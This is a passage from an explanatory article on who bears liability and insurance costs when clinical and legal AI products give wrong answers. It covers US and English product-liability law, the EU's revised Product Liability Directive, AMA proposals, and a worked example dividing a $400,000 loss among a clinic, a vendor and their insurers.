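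Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for the actions of the AI systems they design, train and deploy. If he is right, HeartWise may come to look like an exception, although few of those decisions concern a product that a licensed professional vouched for.

### A mushroom book and a flight chart

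A patient suing a vendor would often prefer product liability to negligence, because some product claims do not require proof that anyone was careless. According to Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm, a court that treats the AI system as a product examines its design, safeguards and warnings, while a court that treats it as a service asks whether the company behaved reasonably, sometimes by a profession's standards.

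American courts have long struggled with products that are mostly information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so product liability law did not apply to the publisher. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. The court added that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

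A grounded AI product that tells a doctor the dose of a blood thinner resembles both the book and the chart. The guideline it cites is information, but the doctor uses the product as an instrument and expects it to find the right page.

Recent cases have concentrated on design. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in its conversations. In March 2026 a California jury found for a woman who blamed her addiction and depression on features of social media platforms such as infinite scroll. The law firm Epstein Becker Green expects courts to keep judging AI systems feature by feature instead of settling on one label.

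Liability also depends on the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the company can be liable for it even if it was not careless. If the vendor meant to keep its library current but failed to load one guideline, the patient could argue that the product had a manufacturing defect. That argument is harder to make about a model that sometimes misdescribes the documents it retrieves, because every copy does so. The patient would have to challenge the design, which often involves asking whether the vendor's choices were reasonable.

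English law depends more on whether the software is part of a physical product. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable even when they are not at fault, but Clyde & Co report the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the Act is unlikely to cover software sold on its own. It may cover an AI-enabled smart fridge. By the same reasoning, an injured patient might have a claim under the Act if the faulty AI was built into a scanner, but probably not if the hospital used the same AI through a website.

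### European law after 9 December 2026

The European Union has removed that distinction for newer products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and services that run in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove fault. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so a model developer could also be liable.

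The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant material, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. It must also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. That second presumption may not help many people injured by AI systems at first, because the EU has postponed much of its AI Act. Clyde & Co give the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for some built into regulated products.

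Vendors cannot exclude or limit this liability to the injured person by contract. A European patient who had a brain bleed after a dosing error could therefore sue the vendor for the full loss, whatever contract the clinic had signed. An insurer that had paid for the patient's treatment and taken over their rights could do the same.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, except for property and data used only for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss. If an AI legal service tells a dismissed worker that they have six months to bring a claim when they have three, and the worker misses the deadline and loses €20,000, they have no claim under the directive because they lost only money. A law firm that had to compensate a client for the same mistake could not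 use the directive to recover the payment from its vendor either.

The directive's preamble treats software, but not information, as a product, so a wrong statement in an e-book does not count as a defect. For medical products, courts will have to decide whether a wrong dose in an AI system's answer is faulty information or the result of faulty software. Faulty software seems the better description when the system retrieved a withdrawn guideline although the new one was available.

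A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped the dismissed worker by making fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims for financial loss where national law allowed them. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Each member state's law now governs such claims.

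### Which insurance policy pays

Insurers bear much of the loss in practice, so a gap in coverage can matter as much as a contract clause. A doctor's malpractice policy normally covers errors in treating patients, whichever tools the doctor used, unless the insurer has added an exclusion for AI.

Such exclusions have begun to appear. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, available from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's wording was the broadest and would have applied to almost any use of AI.

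An exclusion in a general liability policy has little effect on a clinic, because such policies usually leave professional errors to malpractice insurance. It matters more to software vendors, which typically buy a separate policy for errors in their technology. Many of those policies exclude bodily injury, so a clinical AI vendor with both policies could find that neither covers a patient's injury.

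Law firms in England are better protected because the Solicitors Regulation Authority's minimum terms allow insurers only certain exclusions, and mistakes in AI-assisted work are not among them. The compulsory policy should therefore pay a client who lost money because a solicitor relied on a rule that an AI tool invented. An insurer concerned about the risk can raise the premium or decline to insure the firm, but it cannot exclude such claims from the policy.

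Other insurers sell cover made for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured vendors' promises about their AI's performance since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering a policy backed by insurers at the Lloyd's of London market. According to the Financial Times, the policy would not pay for every mistake, but it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. That covers deterioration, so a practice harmed by one of the original 5% of errors would still need ordinary professional cover. Doctronic's malpractice policy for its AI is closer to what a patient needs.

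### The American Medical Association's proposals

In October 2026, the American Medical Association set out a framework for dividing the loss that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. The association argues that nobody should expect physicians to protect patients from harm by AI when they do not control much of how it is built and used (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). The framework also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, 2026).

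Bettelheim reports that in November the association adopted a policy calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended. Under the policy, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors the product causes.

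The last demand is not new. An earlier policy, quoted in Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, assigned all applicable liability to whoever mandates the use of AI. It also held that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses.

Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor how their systems perform, since many are too opaque for a hospital to find the flaws. They have less reason to welcome the association's rule on required products, which would move part of the loss from doctors to hospitals. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

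The association's case is strongest for an employed doctor who must use software that the hospital chose and who cannot check what went into it. Bettelheim gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. However, the phrase "as intended" will cause trouble if a vendor's instructions require the doctor to verify every answer. A doctor who missed an error would then arguably not have used the product as intended, and would lose the protection when it is needed.

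Protecting doctors from liability could also hurt patients unless the insurance requirement passes at the same time, because patients would lose a familiar claim against an insured person. Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 warning about unusual AI advice, observes that patients may struggle to prove a fault in an AI product's design or to learn how it works. According to Medical Brief, the parties may also blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted the liability.

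### A $400,000 loss under three contracts

In the earlier example, a doctor relied on an outdated guideline, a patient bled, and the clinic became liable for $400,000. Suppose the clinic pays the vendor $2,500 a month, or $30,000 a year. Suppose also that a court would put 60% of the blame on the clinic, because its doctor did not open a source marked "superseded", and 40% on the vendor, because its product used that source anyway. The vendor's share would be $160,000.

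Assume that the patient can collect the whole sum from the clinic, and that a patient who sues both collects from each its share. Who finally pays depends on the contract:

| Contract | If the patient sues only the clinic | If the patient sues both |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor promises up-to-date guidelines but caps its liability to the clinic at $30,000 | Clinic $370,000, vendor $30,000 | Clinic $240,000, vendor $160,000 |
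| Vendor promises nothing about accuracy, and the clinic indemnifies it against patients' claims | Clinic $400,000, vendor nothing | Clinic $400,000 and the vendor's legal costs, vendor nothing |
| Vendor accepts its share of the loss, up to $1 million | Clinic $240,000, vendor $160,000 | Clinic $240,000, vendor $160,000 |

Under the first contract, how much the vendor pays depends on whom the patient sues, because the cap limits only what the clinic can recover from the vendor. The indemnity in the second contract also protects the vendor when the patient sues it directly. If the court followed the reasoning in HeartWise, the vendor might owe the patient nothing, and the capped contract would leave the clinic with $370,000 to pay whomever the patient sued.

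The clinic's malpractice insurer would probably pay most of these sums and could then pursue the vendor in the clinic's place. It would have only the clinic's rights, so it could recover no more than $30,000 under the first contract and would factor the rest into premiums.

The second contract can be worse for the clinic than the table shows, because malpractice policies commonly exclude liability that the insured took on by contract. When the patient sues both the clinic and the vendor, the clinic pays $240,000 for its own negligence and $160,000 under its indemnity. It might have to pay the $160,000, and the vendor's legal costs, from its own funds. This risk supports the American Medical Association's objection to such clauses, and it is a good reason for any practice to send the indemnity to its insurer before signing.

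The association's other proposals would help this clinic less. Four doctors own it and chose the product, so moving the loss from the doctor to the organisation would only move it to the same people. Whether the doctor was protected would depend on whether ignoring a visible warning counted as using the product as intended.

### What a vendor would have to measure

The third contract assigns the vendor's share of the loss to the vendor, which can prevent the error most cheaply. One employee at the vendor can replace an outdated guideline for every customer, whereas each clinic would have to discover the problem itself. To offer that contract without guessing, the vendor has to estimate how often its product will cost it money.

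Suppose the vendor serves 1,000 clinics that each ask 10,000 questions a year, and one answer in 10,000 contains a serious error that is the vendor's fault. That makes 1,000 bad answers a year. If doctors catch 90% of them, 100 affect treatment. If 5% of those injure a patient and half of the injured patients claim, the vendor faces 2.5 claims a year. At $160,000 each, the claims cost $400,000 a year, or $400 per clinic, which is 1.3% of the subscription. If doctors caught only half the errors, the cost would rise to $2,000 per clinic, or nearly 7% of the subscription.

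The vendor can measure the error rate by testing whole answers, and could estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in a training version of the product, with the clinics' consent. Injuries and claims are much harder to estimate because there are so few of them. An insurer asked to cover the vendor would probably want the same figures.

The vendor also has to decide which errors to cover. If it covered all of them, clinics would have less reason to read the sources. It could instead cover errors where the log shows that the doctor opened the cited passage and the passage gave no sign of a problem, since the vendor can prevent those errors and the doctor cannot. The vendor would then owe nothing in the example, because the doctor never opened the page.

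An average of 2.5 claims a year also doesn't show the risk that one fault could cause many claims at once. If a single outdated guideline led to 40 claims, the vendor would owe $6.4 million, or 16 years' worth of expected losses. Clyde & Co warn that insurers may struggle to decide whether claims from a shared fault count as one event or several. If the vendor's policy paid up to $5 million per event after a $50,000 deductible, the part of a loss that the vendor must pay first, the vendor would pay $1.4 million itself if the claims counted as one event, and $2 million in deductibles if they counted as 40.

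A vendor could limit that exposure by capping its total payments for the year. All clinics would then draw on the same capped amount, and those whose patients claimed last might recover less than the $30,000 that the first contract offered.
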